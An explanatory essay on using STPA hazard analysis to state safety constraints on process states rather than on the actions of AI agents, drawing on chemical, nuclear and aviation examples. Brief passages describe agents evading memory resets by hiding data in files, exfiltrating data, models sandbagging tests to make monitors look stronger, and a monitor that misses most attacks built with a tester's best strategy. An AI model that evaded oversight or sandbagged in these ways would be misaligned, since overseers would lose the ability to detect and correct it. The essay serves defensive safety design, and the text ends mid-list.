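# Stating hazard constraints on process states rather than on agent actions

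## Hazards, control actions and agents with open-ended tools

A hazard analysis is a study of how a system could cause harm. Engineers do one before they build a system or while they change it, and use it to derive safety constraints, which are requirements the design must meet to prevent the harm. A constraint can apply to the controller ("the software must not start the pump while the outlet valve is shut") or to the process it controls ("the pressure in the pipe must stay below ten bar"). The choice is mostly a matter of convenience for a pump, but it matters much more when the controller is an AI agent, meaning an AI model that chooses and carries out actions step by step through software tools, because nobody can list everything such an agent might do.

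### The four steps of STPA

The vocabulary for both kinds of constraint comes from System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that grew out of the work of Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. Analysts using older methods such as fault trees look for component failures and trace how they spread. Leveson (2011) argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that accidents happen when a constraint on the system's behaviour is not enforced, which can occur even when every component meets its specification.

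Most textbook cases are physical (aircraft, reactors, trains), but the method does not need a physical process. SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025) gives the example of Google Maps, where the "controlled process" is a virtual map. The map is data, so files and bank accounts can be controlled processes too.

The *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas (2018) divides the analysis into four steps, the first of which is to identify losses and hazards. A loss is harm to something that stakeholders value, such as lives, property, a mission or sensitive information. A hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions outside the system. Hazards are limited to states that engineers can control, while losses may also depend on things they cannot. Engineers at a nuclear plant cannot control the wind, for example,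 so deaths downwind are a loss and the release of radioactive material is the hazard. A hazard must also be a state worth preventing altogether. "Aircraft in flight" can lead to a loss, but it is not a hazard because aircraft are built to fly.

Leveson and Thomas want hazards stated "regardless of the cause", and an analyst with more than about seven to ten should start merging them. The analyst then inverts each hazard to get a system-level constraint, so "aircraft violate minimum separation" becomes "aircraft must satisfy minimum separation". *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies the same method to frontier AI. One of its hazards is that safeguards do not match the actual capabilities of the deployed model, which it inverts to get the state that the system must stay out of.

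The second step is to model the control structure, showing which control actions each controller can send to the process below it and what feedback it receives. Each controller also has a process model, which consists of its beliefs about the process and can be wrong.

In the third step the analyst goes through the control actions one at a time and looks for unsafe control actions, which are actions that lead to a hazard in a particular context. There are four ways for an action to be unsafe:

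1. The controller does not provide the action, and its absence leads to a hazard.
2. The controller provides the action, and that leads to a hazard.
3. The controller provides a potentially safe action too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The action goes on too long or stops too soon. This applies only to continuous actions such as braking.

The analyst has to specify the context in which an action is unsafe, because engineers would leave an action out of the design if it were unsafe in every context. That context may be the state of the process or earlier actions. Timing may be the hardest part to get right for AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) identifies wrong timing and wrong duration as particularly challenging, because human controllers and AI can work at very different speeds.

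The fourth step is to find loss scenarios, which are the reasons a controller might take an unsafe action or a safe action might not take effect. For example, an aircraft's automatic brake might stay off during landing because the wheel-speed signal briefly reached zero and the controller treated the aircraft as stopped.

STPA therefore contains both forms of constraint. The separation rule for aircraft is a state constraint because it requires a condition on the state of the process to hold at all times, whatever anyone does. The third step produces action constraints, which require a controller to take or not to take a named action, usually in a given context. The *STPA Handbook* gives the example that the automatic brake must not command braking during a normal takeoff. Action constraints exist to prevent hazardous states, since every unsafe control action must trace back to at least one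 hazard.

According to John Thomas, co-author of the *STPA Handbook*, action constraints can go quite far in replacing the state constraints they serve. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, gives templates that turn each unsafe action into a rule of the form "controller X should not provide command Y when E", and holds that the complete set of unsafe control actions "will fully bound the necessary safe behavior". If so, a controller that obeys all the rules never does anything that leads to a listed hazard. This depends on the set being complete. Leveson and Thomas call the four categories of unsafe control action "provably complete", but that claim covers only the columns of the table, not the rows, which are the control actions that the analyst has to supply.

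### The batch reactor

Leveson's standard example is a real accident at a chemical plant in England, retold in Leveson and Stephanopoulos (2014), *A system-theoretic, control-inspired view and approach to process safety*. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of cooling water into a reflux condenser, which carried heat away from the reactor. Its specification required it to leave all controls where they were and sound an alarm if it detected a fault anywhere in the plant. When it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, it sounded the alarm and froze the controls. Catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only started to increase the cooling water, so the flow of water stayed low. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted, and the contents escaped into the atmosphere, even though no component had failed.

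Leveson derives the missing constraint in three steps. The system requirement is that the temperature in the reactor stays below a given level. Once the designers decide to cool with a condenser, this becomes a requirement that water flows whenever catalyst is added. Once they decide that software will control the valves, it becomes "The water valve must always be open when the catalyst valve is open." In her earlier lecture notes, *Software System Safety* (2004), Leveson words the software requirement differently: "Software must always open water valve before catalyst valve".

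If "added" is read as "present", the rule about flowing water is a pure state constraint. Anyone with a flow meter and a catalyst gauge can check it at any moment, without knowing who moved which valve. The rule about opening the water valve first is an action constraint on the computer. Suppose the computer opens the water valve, then the catalyst valve, and then the water main bursts. The computer has obeyed its rule and the water valve is open, but no water flows and the reactor heats up. A constraint can be placed on temperature, flow, valve position or the order of commands. In that sequence, each is easier for software to enforce than the one before, but relies on one more assumption about how the plant behaves.

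In the accident, water was flowing, but too slowly, so the flow rule as worded arguably held until the end. A computer that opened the water valve a crack, added the catalyst and then froze would also satisfy the ordering rule. Only the temperature limit was clearly broken. To be usable, the flow rule needs a minimum rate, and the action constraint would have to cover omissions, because the computer's error was to stop raising the flow.

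People also need different things to use each form. Leveson and Stephanopoulos list four conditions for control, which go back to the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby: the controller must have a goal, be able to affect the system's state, have a model of the system, and be able to find out what state it is in. A state constraint supplies the goal, but its users must provide the other three. Real plants have had accidents when the fourth condition was not met. At Three Mile Island, the display showed whether a valve had power, but the operators thought it showed whether the valve had moved. At BP's Texas City refinery, which exploded in 2005, the tower had no sensor above its maximum permitted liquid level, so the operators could not see how dangerous its state had become.

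An action constraint requires less at run time than a state constraint. The software can follow "water valve first" by checking its own record of commands, without a flow meter. But whoever writes the rule must list in advance every command that bears on the hazard, know what each one does, and have good reason to think that nothing else will move the process into the hazardous state.

Neither form covers path constraints, which concern the order or history of steps and cannot be checked from any single state. (The valve rule is a borderline case, because "do not open the catalyst valve while the water valve is shut" has the same effect and needs only the present state.) Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, apply STPA to a calendar agent and arrive at two clear examples. Each change to an event must be followed directly by one email to every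 attendee, which is a rule about sequence. No email may contain details that are private from its recipient, or anything derived from them, which is a rule about where the email's content came from.

### Why the list of actions has no end

The reactor computer controlled two valves. Each could be opened or closed, which makes four commands, and each command can be unsafe in four ways, so the table has sixteen cells. An analyst can fill in every cell and know that the table is complete. This remains practical for considerably larger tables. Mylius, in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), numbered control actions up to at least 24 and found several unsafe variants for each. That takes more work, but the same method applies because every control action has a name.

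An AI agent works in a loop. *Planarian* (2026), a paper on managing the state that agents change, describes a program called a harness that calls the model, carries out the tool calls the model outputs, and feeds the results back for the next round. The tools give access to local files, local commands and remote services. The agent's controlled process therefore consists of files, running programs and whatever the remote services hold. The process state consists of the values of all the relevant variables at one moment.

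Some agents have tools almost as narrow as a valve. The calendar agent that Doshi and colleagues studied can only list events, update an event and send an email. They chose a narrow agent because it is hard to state precise safety requirements for a general-purpose one. But the email tool accepts free text. In their example, the agent resolves a clash in a user's diary by moving a meeting, and tells the user's colleagues that the reason is an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease. The agent chose a suitable tool and suitable recipients, so the error was only in the text of the email.

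A shell is a program that takes a line of text and runs it as a command, so the text is the whole action. An STPA diagram shows the shell as one arrow labelled "run command", so the table of unsafe actions has either one row or a row for every possible command. There are about 4 × 10³⁹ strings of twenty printable characters. Nearly all are gibberish, but many are meaningful, and many of those have the same effect. An agent can change a file by editing it in place, redirecting output into it, renaming another file over it, restoring an old backup, or running a script that does any of these. The same text can also have different effects at different times. The command "python tidy.py" does whatever tidy.py contains, and the agent may have written that file a minute earlier. Lists of forbidden commands therefore let some harmful commands through.

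Grouping commands into abstract control actions saves an analyst from listing every string, but it works less well for a shell than for a cockpit. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with an abstract action such as "climb manoeuvre" and leaving the individual levers and switches for later. In a cockpit this refinement ends because the number of levers is finite, whereas in a shell it has no end. An analyst could use a single row for "commands that alter the ledger", but could only decide whether a command belongs there by working out what state it would produce. Leveson and Thomas warn against this kind of entry, in which the analyst replaces the context with the result ("provides Brake command resulting in a collision"). The rule "the agent must not run commands that alter the ledger" is therefore a state constraint, and the analyst might as well write it as one.

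Action lists have another gap, unrelated to their length. People who write them tend to list only what the agent must not do, so they miss the first of the four categories, a necessary action that was not taken. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, measured how much this matters for coding agents on SusVibes, a benchmark of real software tasks with separate tests for function and security. They looked only at runs that passed the functional tests. With GLM-5.3, 80.77% of those runs failed the security tests, 30.00% involved a forbidden action, and 56.92% involved an undone safety step. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the last two figures were 33.52% and 45.60%.

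The split between the two causes is less certain than the overall failure rate, because another AI model, GPT-5.6-Sol, assigned the labels and the two categories overlap. In one run, the agent added a "remember me" option to a web application but never wrote the server-side check that rejects expired sessions, so an old cookie still worked. Readers could classify this as either a missing check or insecure code. The state constraint "the server accepts no session past its lifetime" doesn't depend on that choice, because the run violates it under either label.

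### An accounts agent

A small invented case makes it easier to compare the forms. A company gives an agent the bookkeeping for one project. The agent pays invoices, places orders, chases missing receipts and files the paperwork. It has a shell, tools for reading and writing files, a payment tool and an email account. The company sets three constraints:

- Last year's ledger file must not change.
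- Project money spent plus project money committed must stay within $5,000.
- Outsiders must not be able to read the customer list.

None of them mentions a tool. The ledger constraint covers all the ways listed above of altering a file, and any that nobody has thought of.

The budget example shows how much context a constraint on actions would have to include. Suppose the project has spent $3,200 and committed another $1,500 to unpaid orders, for a total of $4,700. The agent then pays $400. If the payment settles one of those orders, $400 moves from "committed" to "spent" and the total stays at $4,700. If it is for something new, the total rises to $5,100 and exceeds the $5,000 limit. The tool and the amount are the same in both cases. The total can also exceed the limit while the agent does nothing, if nobody cancels a $500 subscription before it renews overnight.

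The agent might loosen the permissions on the customer list, attach the list to an email or copy it into a shared folder. The copy is harmless if the folder is private, but it is a breach if a colleague made the folder public last week.

Suppose the company also wants a manager to approve every payment before it goes out. That is a path constraint, and none of the three lines above can express it, because the bank balance after a payment is the same whether or not the payment was approved.

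The company has three short constraints on states instead of a list of forbidden actions that it could never finish. But it must be able to measure the ledger, the budget and the access rights, it has no say over how the agent stays within the constraints, and it has no protection against a bad state that it did not think to write down. How much an analyst gains or loses by constraining states instead of actions depends on how serious each of these drawbacks is in practice.

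## Writing a hazard as a constraint on the state

The accounts agent's three constraints are short, but nobody could check them as written. Before anyone can write a program to do so, someone has to decide whether renaming the ledger file counts as changing it, and who counts as an outsider for the customer list. Leveson and Thomas describe the step from hazard to constraint as "simply invert the condition", and the inversion is simple, but most of the work comes before and after it.

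### Boundary, hazard, inversion

The analyst first draws the system boundary. Leveson and Thomas recommend including the parts that the designers have some control over. For the accounts agent, those are the company's file server, backups, sharing settings, bank account and orders. Suppliers and their prices are outside. A subscription is inside even though the supplier triggers the renewal, because the company can cancel it. A copy of the customer list that has reached a stranger's inbox is outside, because the company can no longer make it unreadable. The constraint on the list must therefore work while every copy is still on machines that the company controls.

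The analyst then states each hazard in three parts: the system, the unsafe condition, and a link to the losses that could follow. For the accounts agent, this gives:

- Last year's ledger differs from the version the auditors approved. (Loss: the company cannot support its accounts.)
- The project has spent and committed more than its $5,000. (Loss: money.)
- Someone outside the company can read the customer list. (Loss: customers' privacy.)

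None of these mentions the agent. "The agent edits the ledger" is a cause, and an analyst who recorded it as the hazard could easily overlook other causes, such as failing disks and careless colleagues. Leveson and Thomas also advise against words such as "unsafe", "unintended" and "accidental", since the hazard should define what unsafe means. "Unauthorised change to the ledger" has much the same problem, because someone still has to specify which changes are authorised.

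To turn a hazard into a constraint, the analyst keeps the same system, reverses the condition and links the constraint to the hazard. One constraint can prevent several hazards, and preventing a hazard can require more than one constraint.

However, inversion can make checking harder. A single public link proves the third hazard, because the hazard exists if even one outsider can read one copy of the list. To prove the constraint, that no outsider can read any copy, the company has to find every copy and everyone who can open it. This matters less for the ledger, which is one file, and the budget, which is one sum.

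### Choosing what to measure

The usual way to check that a file has not changed is to compute a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of its contents. The hash changes if even one digit in the ledger does, but it doesn't depend on the file's name, location or permissions. If the agent moves the ledger to another folder and leaves an altered copy in its place, a check that follows the original file will pass, even though everyone in the company is working from the altered copy. The check should therefore read whatever file is at the location the accounting software uses.

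Permissions are worth including too, because giving every user the right to edit the ledger changes none of its figures but lets the next mistaken command change them. Backups need different wording, because "the backups must not change" would fail every night when the backup program runs. The company must be able to restore the ledger, so the condition should be that at least two backups have the right fingerprint.

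For the budget, the main choice is whether to count commitments. The project has spent $3,200 and has $1,500 of unpaid orders. If the constraint covered only money spent, the agent would appear to have $1,800 left and could order that much more. The total would reach $6,500 as the invoices came in, and the company would already owe the money by the time the check failed. If commitments count, the check fails when the agent places the order, which the company may still be able to cancel. The $500 subscription from the earlier example should also count. It brings the current total to $5,200, so the company learns before the renewal that the project is over budget.

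Some commitments leave no entry in the order system. If the agent emails a supplier to say "we'll take all twenty chairs", it may have bound the company to buy them. The company can address this by telling suppliers that only a numbered purchase order binds it, which makes the order system an accurate measure of what it owes. This is simpler than using software to search the agent's emails for promises, which would miss some.

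"Outsiders" is the least clear word in the three constraints. It might include a freelance bookkeeper or a former employee whose account still works. It might also include the AI provider whose servers process everything the agent reads, in which case the agent can never open the list. The company can avoid this ambiguity by naming the accounts that may read the list and treating everyone else as an outsider.

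The constraint must also define what counts as the list. A scan can find exact copies by their fingerprints and partial copies by searching for customers' email addresses. It will not reliably find a customer's details reworded in the body of a message, which is a problem of tracking where information has flowed.

### Limits and margins

An analyst can decide what to measure before knowing the limit. One of Leveson and Thomas's constraints requires an aircraft to slow down within "TBD seconds" of landing, at a rate also to be determined. The project budget's hazard is known to begin at $5,000, but an alarm set at that amount sounds too late. Engineers therefore keep the process inside a safety envelope, a set of permitted states that leaves a margin before the hazard.

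That margin depends on how far the state can move before anyone stops it. Suppose the total can grow by at most *r* dollars a day, a response takes effect after *t* days, and the measured total can be too low by up to *e* dollars. The alarm then has to be set no higher than 5,000 − *r* × *t* − *e* dollars.

If the agent can place ten orders a day of up to $300 each, and an accountant checks the total once a day, *r* × *t* is $3,000. The alarm has to go off at $2,000, so the project can't safely use most of its money. If software instead checks each order before it goes out, the margin only has to cover changes that happen without a new order, such as exchange rate movements. With $2,000 of orders in euros and a possible swing of 5%, the margin is $100, and the limit can rise to $4,900.

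The ledger and the customer list have no such number, because a file either matches its fingerprint or does not. A margin for them has to be a separate condition that fails earlier. For the ledger, the condition could be that only the finance manager's account can write to the file. For the list, it could be that no copy sits in a folder that ordinary staff can make public. The agent would then violate the constraint by copying the list into such a folder, even if nobody had made the folder public. The drawback is that the constraint also forbids some harmless copies.

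Limiting how fast a state can change also gives more time to respond. In its April 2026 risk update on the model Claude Mythos Preview, the AI developer Anthropic lists network limits on how fast data can leave sensitive environments. They are meant to make stealing model weights, the very large files that make up a trained model, slower and easier to detect. At an illustrative ten megabytes per second, two terabytes of weights would take more than two days to copy. A five-megabyte customer list would take half a second, so this kind of limit would not protect the accounts agent's company.

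### When the constraint is violated

Leveson and Thomas add a second form of constraint, which states what must happen once the hazard exists to prevent or limit the loss. For example, if aircraft come too close, this must be detected and a collision prevented. The constraint does not mention a collision avoidance system, because naming one so early could rule out better designs.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* adds a third level, for recovery after a loss. One of its hazards is that an AI system has more permissions than its task requires. The first constraint limits permissions to the minimum. The second requires the developer's system to detect any excess permissions and revoke them before the AI uses them. If the AI has already used them and caused losses, the third requires the developer to undo everything the AI did with them, including removing any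 accounts or credentials it created.

The second and third levels bring actions back into the analysis, since someone has to detect, revoke and restore. But the list of actions is short, and the company chooses them itself. It needs to choose carefully, because a response can also cause harm. The batch reactor overheated because its computer followed its response rule exactly and froze the controls. If the accounts agent's company froze all payments whenever the budget went over its limit, it would fail to pay for goods it had already ordered. It should block new orders instead, because paying for existing orders does not raise the total.

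With these choices made, the three constraints look like this:

| First wording | Finished constraint | Response to a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's ledger file must not change. | The file that the accounting software opens has the approved fingerprint, only the finance manager's account can write to it, and at least two backups match it. | Restore the ledger and its permissions before anyone uses the figures. |
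| Project money spent plus project money committed must stay within $5,000. | Payments, open purchase orders and the next renewal of each subscription total no more than $4,900. | Block new orders, keep paying for existing ones, and cancel what can be cancelled until the total is back under the limit. |
| Outsiders must not be able to read the customer list. | Only six named accounts can open any copy, and no copy is in a folder that ordinary staff can make public. | Close the access, find out who opened the list, and tell the customers affected. |

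The third constraint needs the most cautious margin because the company cannot undo the disclosure of its customer list to a stranger, whereas it can restore the ledger completely and can often cancel an order.

### Forbidding bad states or listing good ones

An analyst who inverts a hazard forbids certain states and permits all the others. The analyst can instead list the permitted states and forbid everything else. For the budget, the two methods give the same result because one number divides the permitted states from the forbidden ones. For the ledger, only a permitted list makes sense, because the fingerprint identifies the one correct version and listing all the wrong ones would be impractical. The customer list constraint could be written either way, but "only these six accounts" is much easier to check than "no outsiders".

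Permitted lists work well when the acceptable states are few, known in advance and slow to change. Anthropic, for instance, lets only pre-approved software run on employees' devices. Mylius's *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* describes another case, in which a company regularly resets an agent's memory and the agent evades the resets by hiding information in local files. No one could list all the places and codes the agent might use. But if its disk holds nothing that needs to survive the reset, the company can restore the disk from a known copy and check that the two match.

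A permitted list would work poorly for the accounts agent's working folder, because the agent's job is to put new files there. The company can only forbid particular conditions, such as a file that contains a bank password or a script that runs automatically at startup.

Omissions from a permitted list are also easier to notice than omissions from a forbidden list. If an analyst leaves out a good state, the agent gets stuck and somebody complains, but a missing bad state may go unnoticed until the harm occurs. That is a good reason to prefer permitted lists where they are practical, although complaints can lead to exceptions. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* describes how permission exceptions, each of them reasonable, can build up over weeks and months until the controls have much less margin than their designers intended.

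### Two published analyses

Mylius analysed an AI agent that helps with research inside an AI company, and drew the system boundary around the company, with the internet outside it. Mylius found 18 hazards and prints four of them. All four are actions by the agent: transmitting sensitive data to external entities, creating unauthorised communication channels, hiding sensitive data in harmless-looking outputs, and installing backdoors. Inverting the first gives "The LLM agent must not transmit sensitive data to external entities", which constrains an action, even though Mylius quotes the STPA definition of a hazard as a system state.

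The first three hazards are largely different routes to the same state, in which people outside the company can read its sensitive data. A single hazard describing that state would replace most of their content and would also cover exposure through a badly configured server or a careless employee. Mylius used narrower wording because the analysis was specifically about theft by the agent. But with that wording, each new method of theft could add another hazard to a list that is already about twice as long as Leveson and Thomas recommend. The term "external entities", like "outsiders", also leaves unclear whether a cloud provider that stores the company's code is included.

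*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* covers a similar case, a coding agent inside a generic AI developer, reconstructed from public documents. It lists eight hazards, most of them worded as conditions, and acknowledges that other analysts could plausibly derive a different set from the same documents.

Some of the resulting constraints are close to measurable. A program can list an agent's permissions, although a person may have to judge which ones the task needs. Another constraint requires the time taken to detect and stop an action to be shorter than the AI's "operational velocity". This compares a time with a speed, but it can be restated to require that the developer can detect and stop an action in less time than its effects take to become irreversible. According to the paper's public sources, the delay before human review is around 30 minutes, so an analyst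 can look for actions by the agent that could do permanent damage sooner than that.

H-4, the mismatch between safeguards and the deployed model, is the paper's main example and is much harder to measure. Its inversion, SC-4a, requires safeguards and oversight to "match or exceed" the model's capabilities and autonomy at all times. There is no common scale for comparing a review process with a model's ability to write code. Tests may also understate what the model can do.

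Anthropic's risk update on Mythos Preview shows how much a safeguard's measured performance can depend on the test. The current version of one automated monitor, which reads the prompts and outputs of the company's internal agents, flagged 100% of a set of synthetic transcripts in which a model behaved dangerously or schemed. It flagged roughly 0% of attacks that used the best strategy found by a human tester from METR, an independent AI evaluator. Whether the monitor is strong enough for the model depends on whether the model could find that strategy by itself. Anthropic thought this unlikely, based on a judgement about the model rather than a measurement of the safeguard.

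A developer could replace SC-4a with a narrower constraint that software can check, such as "no model works on internal tasks until the current monitor has caught 95% of the attacks that this model wrote in testing". This also addresses a risk the paper raises, that a new model can arrive overnight while the monitoring still suits the old one. But a model that attacks badly in tests, on purpose or not, would make the monitor look better than it is. The response constraint, SC-4b, needs the same missing measurement, because it requires the system to detect a mismatch and then improve the safeguards or restrict the model.

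### Invariant tests at AI developers

Some developers already check state constraints automatically with invariant tests. An invariant is a condition that is true at the start and stays true after every possible step. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* lists automated invariant tests among developers' controls and gives file access and bandwidth as examples of what they hold constant. It attributes invariant testing to Anthropic's Mythos Preview update. The same passage appears in Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* and its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6.

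Anthropic's own description is narrower. It covers tests that run automatically, where appropriate, to ensure that new infrastructure code does not break security invariants. The only example is a test that checks that two machines can't send each other traffic if they aren't supposed to be able to. The passage does not mention file access or bandwidth. Bandwidth limits appear elsewhere in the April and February documents, as a control on the network rather than a test of new code.

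The network example is still a good state constraint. It names two machines and a condition, and the test fails whether an engineer made a typing error or an agent opened the connection deliberately. It checks whether traffic *can* pass, so it can fail before any traffic has passed. However, a test that runs on new code could miss a change that someone makes directly to the network settings, at least until the next run.

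A 2026 incident showed why such conditions need testing. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude models reached the internet during security evaluations because an outside organisation had misconfigured the test environment, and they gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic now requires organisations that evaluate its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*.

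Someone also has to decide what the invariants are and keep them up to date. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* found that public documents describe developers' invariant tests, access controls, command lists and sandboxes, but not who writes the policy that each one enforces. The companies may well have people who do this. The accounts agent's company needs someone too. If the auditors correct an error in last year's ledger, somebody has to approve a new fingerprint, and it should not be the agent.

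## How nuclear power and aviation moved from listed events to system states

Before the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, each emergency procedure at a nuclear plant dealt with one kind of accident, such as a burst steam pipe, and operators had to identify the accident before they could choose a procedure. The list of possible accidents was open-ended, like the list of shell commands an agent might run. After Three Mile Island, regulators and plant owners began to organise the procedures around the condition of the plant instead. Aircraft designers made a similar change when they built flight controls that keep an aircraft within set limits whatever the pilot commands.

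### Procedures that start with a diagnosis

According to Lochbaum's *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants* (2016), the old procedures gave workers no help until they had found the cause of the problem, and little help afterwards if the equipment they were told to use had failed. *La conduite incidentelle et accidentelle*, a chapter from the French nuclear safety authority (ASNR), adds that operators had no way to revise the diagnosis if the plant then did not behave as the diagnosis predicted.

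At Three Mile Island, three things went wrong together. A relief valve stuck open, which had the same effect as a hole in the cooling system. The steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor's cooling water, temporarily lost their own water supply. The plant also lost emergency water injection because the operators misunderstood what was happening. Engineers had planned for faults like the stuck valve only one at a time.

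Writing more procedures would not have solved this. Twenty faults that can each be present or absent give just over a million combinations, before accounting for their order and timing. ASNR points out that a much longer list would also have made it practically impossible for operators to pick the right procedure.

### The American requirement

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set out its response in NUREG-0737, which dealt with emergency procedures in item I.C.1. *Emergency Procedure Guidelines Development*, by Combustion Engineering, a reactor manufacturer that had to comply, says the new guidelines had to address several failures at once, such as the loss of both the main and the backup water supply to the steam generators. They also had to cover operators' errors and give alternatives for when the first remedy failed. The review standard that the NRC (2007) later used still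 calls for steps in an order that "allows mitigation without first having diagnosed the specific event".

Operators work instead from critical safety functions, the few things a plant must keep doing no matter what has gone wrong. US plants had to install a display covering at least five subjects: control of the nuclear reaction, cooling of the core, the integrity of the cooling system, radioactivity, and conditions in the containment building.

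Combustion Engineering kept event-based guidance alongside the new kind. An operator who recognises the event follows the guideline for it. The actions each guideline gives for the first few minutes also suit other events with similar symptoms, so a wrong diagnosis should do little harm at that stage. An operator who doesn't understand the event, or can't confirm the first diagnosis, checks reactivity, heat removal, pressure and water inventory, then looks up corrective actions for whichever function is failing. This seems a sensible compromise, since a correct diagnosis is still useful.

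### The French state-oriented approach

The French utility EDF and the reactor builder Framatome went further, and began discussing their proposal with the safety authorities in 1984. EDF and AREVA's *PCSR* (2012), a safety report for a reactor design proposed in Britain, gives the reasoning. The possible combinations of events and failures are unlimited, but they lead to "a limited number of plant physical states". Six functions describe those states:

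- the nuclear reaction in the core
- the amount of water in the primary circuit, which cools the core
- the removal of leftover heat from that circuit
- the integrity of the steam generators
- the amount of water in the steam generators
- the integrity of the containment building

If each function had three grades, from normal to badly degraded, there would be 729 combinations. Many need the same response, so engineers can merge them. The British design has 17 strategies for the reactor and one for the fuel pool. If too little heat is leaving the primary circuit, for example, operators pump water in and let hot fluid out. If the circuit is cooling too fast, they stabilise the temperature and lower the pressure to protect the reactor vessel from thermal shock.

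This approach assumes that the right response depends on the plant's present state, not on how it got there. ASNR describes how engineers had to establish this. They analysed the plant using balances of mass, energy and momentum, and described each state in quantities that instruments could measure. They then looked for actions that would help whichever event had led to that state, without causing problems later. A few event-specific instructions remain, for cases such as faulty control rods and the loss of the main electricity grid.

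Operators assess the plant's state, act, and then assess it again. EDF and AREVA argue that this helps operators recover from their own mistakes, because a wrong action that degrades the plant changes the diagnosis, and therefore the strategy. An event-based procedure would need a separate entry for each such mistake.

EDF introduced the approach gradually, starting with a last-resort procedure that supplemented the event-based ones. A safety engineer, separate from the operators, repeatedly checked the plant's condition and could tell them to abandon their current procedure, for instance if the temperature at the core outlet passed 350 °C. The Penly and Golfech plants had a wider set of state-based procedures when they started up in 1990. France's older 900-megawatt reactors could not use the full version until the late 1990s, when EDF fitted them with gauges for the water level in the reactor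 vessel.

### How well the new procedures performed

The argument for the change is stronger than the evidence that it improved performance. Serious reactor accidents are too rare for a useful comparison of outcomes before and after. ASNR reports that the French safety engineer's checks mostly confirmed the main actions slightly after the event procedure had called for them. In some cases with several failures, the checks added a step, such as isolating a steam generator.

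In the United States, the NRC began auditing the rewritten procedures in 1984, according to its *Task HF4*. It later inspected 28 plants, focusing more on whether the procedures were technically sound and usable. These checks did not measure how accidents turn out.

Massaiu says the new procedures reduce the effort of identifying a disturbance, but reports the view of human factors researchers that operators still have to do harder thinking, such as judging whether a procedure's entry conditions apply. The studies cited for this include *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (Roth, Mumaw and Lewis, 1994). Crews in simulators also take steps that no procedure calls for, and most of those steps help.

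An event in Ohio shows both the appeal of the approach and one of its limits. The NRC's *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985) describes how one main pump supplying the steam generators stopped and the other lost its steam. An operator then made an error, two valves malfunctioned, and both backup pumps shut down. It is hard to imagine a procedure written for that exact sequence, but the resulting state, with no water reaching the steam generators, was simple to describe. The generators had almost boiled dry before the crew restored the supply and brought the plant to a stable shutdown.

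To do that, the crew had to correct the error, open the valves and reset the pumps, partly by working outside the control room. The state showed them what the plant needed, but they still had to find out what was broken in order to provide it. (One recovery can't show how the same crew would have done with different procedures.)

### Limits written into the licence

Emergency procedures apply once something has gone wrong. US reactors also have limits for ordinary operation, called technical specifications, which form part of the licence. eCFR's *Technical specifications*, from the online edition of US federal regulations, gives the rule behind them, 10 CFR 50.36. It includes four kinds of requirement that together work as a system of state constraints:

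| Requirement | What it covers | What must happen |
|---|---|---|
| Safety limit | Process variables that protect the physical barriers around radioactive material | If the plant exceeds the limit, the operator shuts down the reactor and needs the NRC's permission to restart |
| Limiting safety system setting | The point at which automatic protection starts | The protection must correct the problem before the plant reaches the safety limit |
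| Limiting condition for operation | The lowest acceptable performance of equipment needed for safe operation | If the plant falls short, the operator shuts down the reactor or follows a permitted remedy |
| Surveillance requirement | Tests, calibrations and inspections | The operator checks that equipment and operation stay within the other limits |

NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants* (2005) contains very few safety limits, under one heading for the reactor core and another for coolant pressure. The core limit can apply to combinations of variables, which at one plant, according to the NRC, are reactor power and coolant flow, temperature and pressure. A power level that is safe at full flow may be unsafe at low flow, so a separate limit on each variable would either permit some dangerous combinations or forbid many safe ones.

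The limits come from the plant's safety analysis. In an example from the NRC, if the analysis assumes a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, that becomes the limit. A limit therefore marks the edge of what engineers have shown to be safe, and damage may begin only some way beyond it.

Limiting conditions for operation apply to the protective equipment as well as to the process, while the accounts agent's constraints mostly cover only the process. The NRC explains that these conditions generally require every redundant part of a safety system to work, so that the plant can tolerate a single failure. A reactor with one broken emergency pump can violate its specifications even when nothing is wrong with the core.

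The rule sets no deadlines for these responses, but the plants' specifications do. Operators commonly have 72 hours to repair one of two emergency cooling trains before they must start shutting down the reactor. If coolant pressure exceeds its limit during operation, they usually have one hour to correct the pressure and shut down the reactor. The accounts agent's company could set similar deadlines for its backups. If one of the two required copies fails its check, the agent might keep working for a day while someone replaces that copy. If both fail, the agent should stop at once.

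Shutdown is a useful response because it usually makes a reactor safer, although the core still needs cooling. Under the same regulation, a plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel must likewise correct the problem or stop the affected process after exceeding a safety limit, unless stopping would reduce the safety margin further. Stopping a software agent can also leave a job in a bad state, for example halfway through moving a database.

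### Flight envelope protection

An aircraft in the air has no equivalent of shutdown, so its controls have to keep it within limits while it flies. The flight envelope is the range of conditions in which an aircraft can fly safely. On an Airbus A330, the pilot's sidestick sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. In normal operation, the computers enforce limits that include:

- **Angle of attack**, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it is too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift.
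- **Bank**, the sideways tilt of the aircraft, which the computers limit to about 67 degrees.
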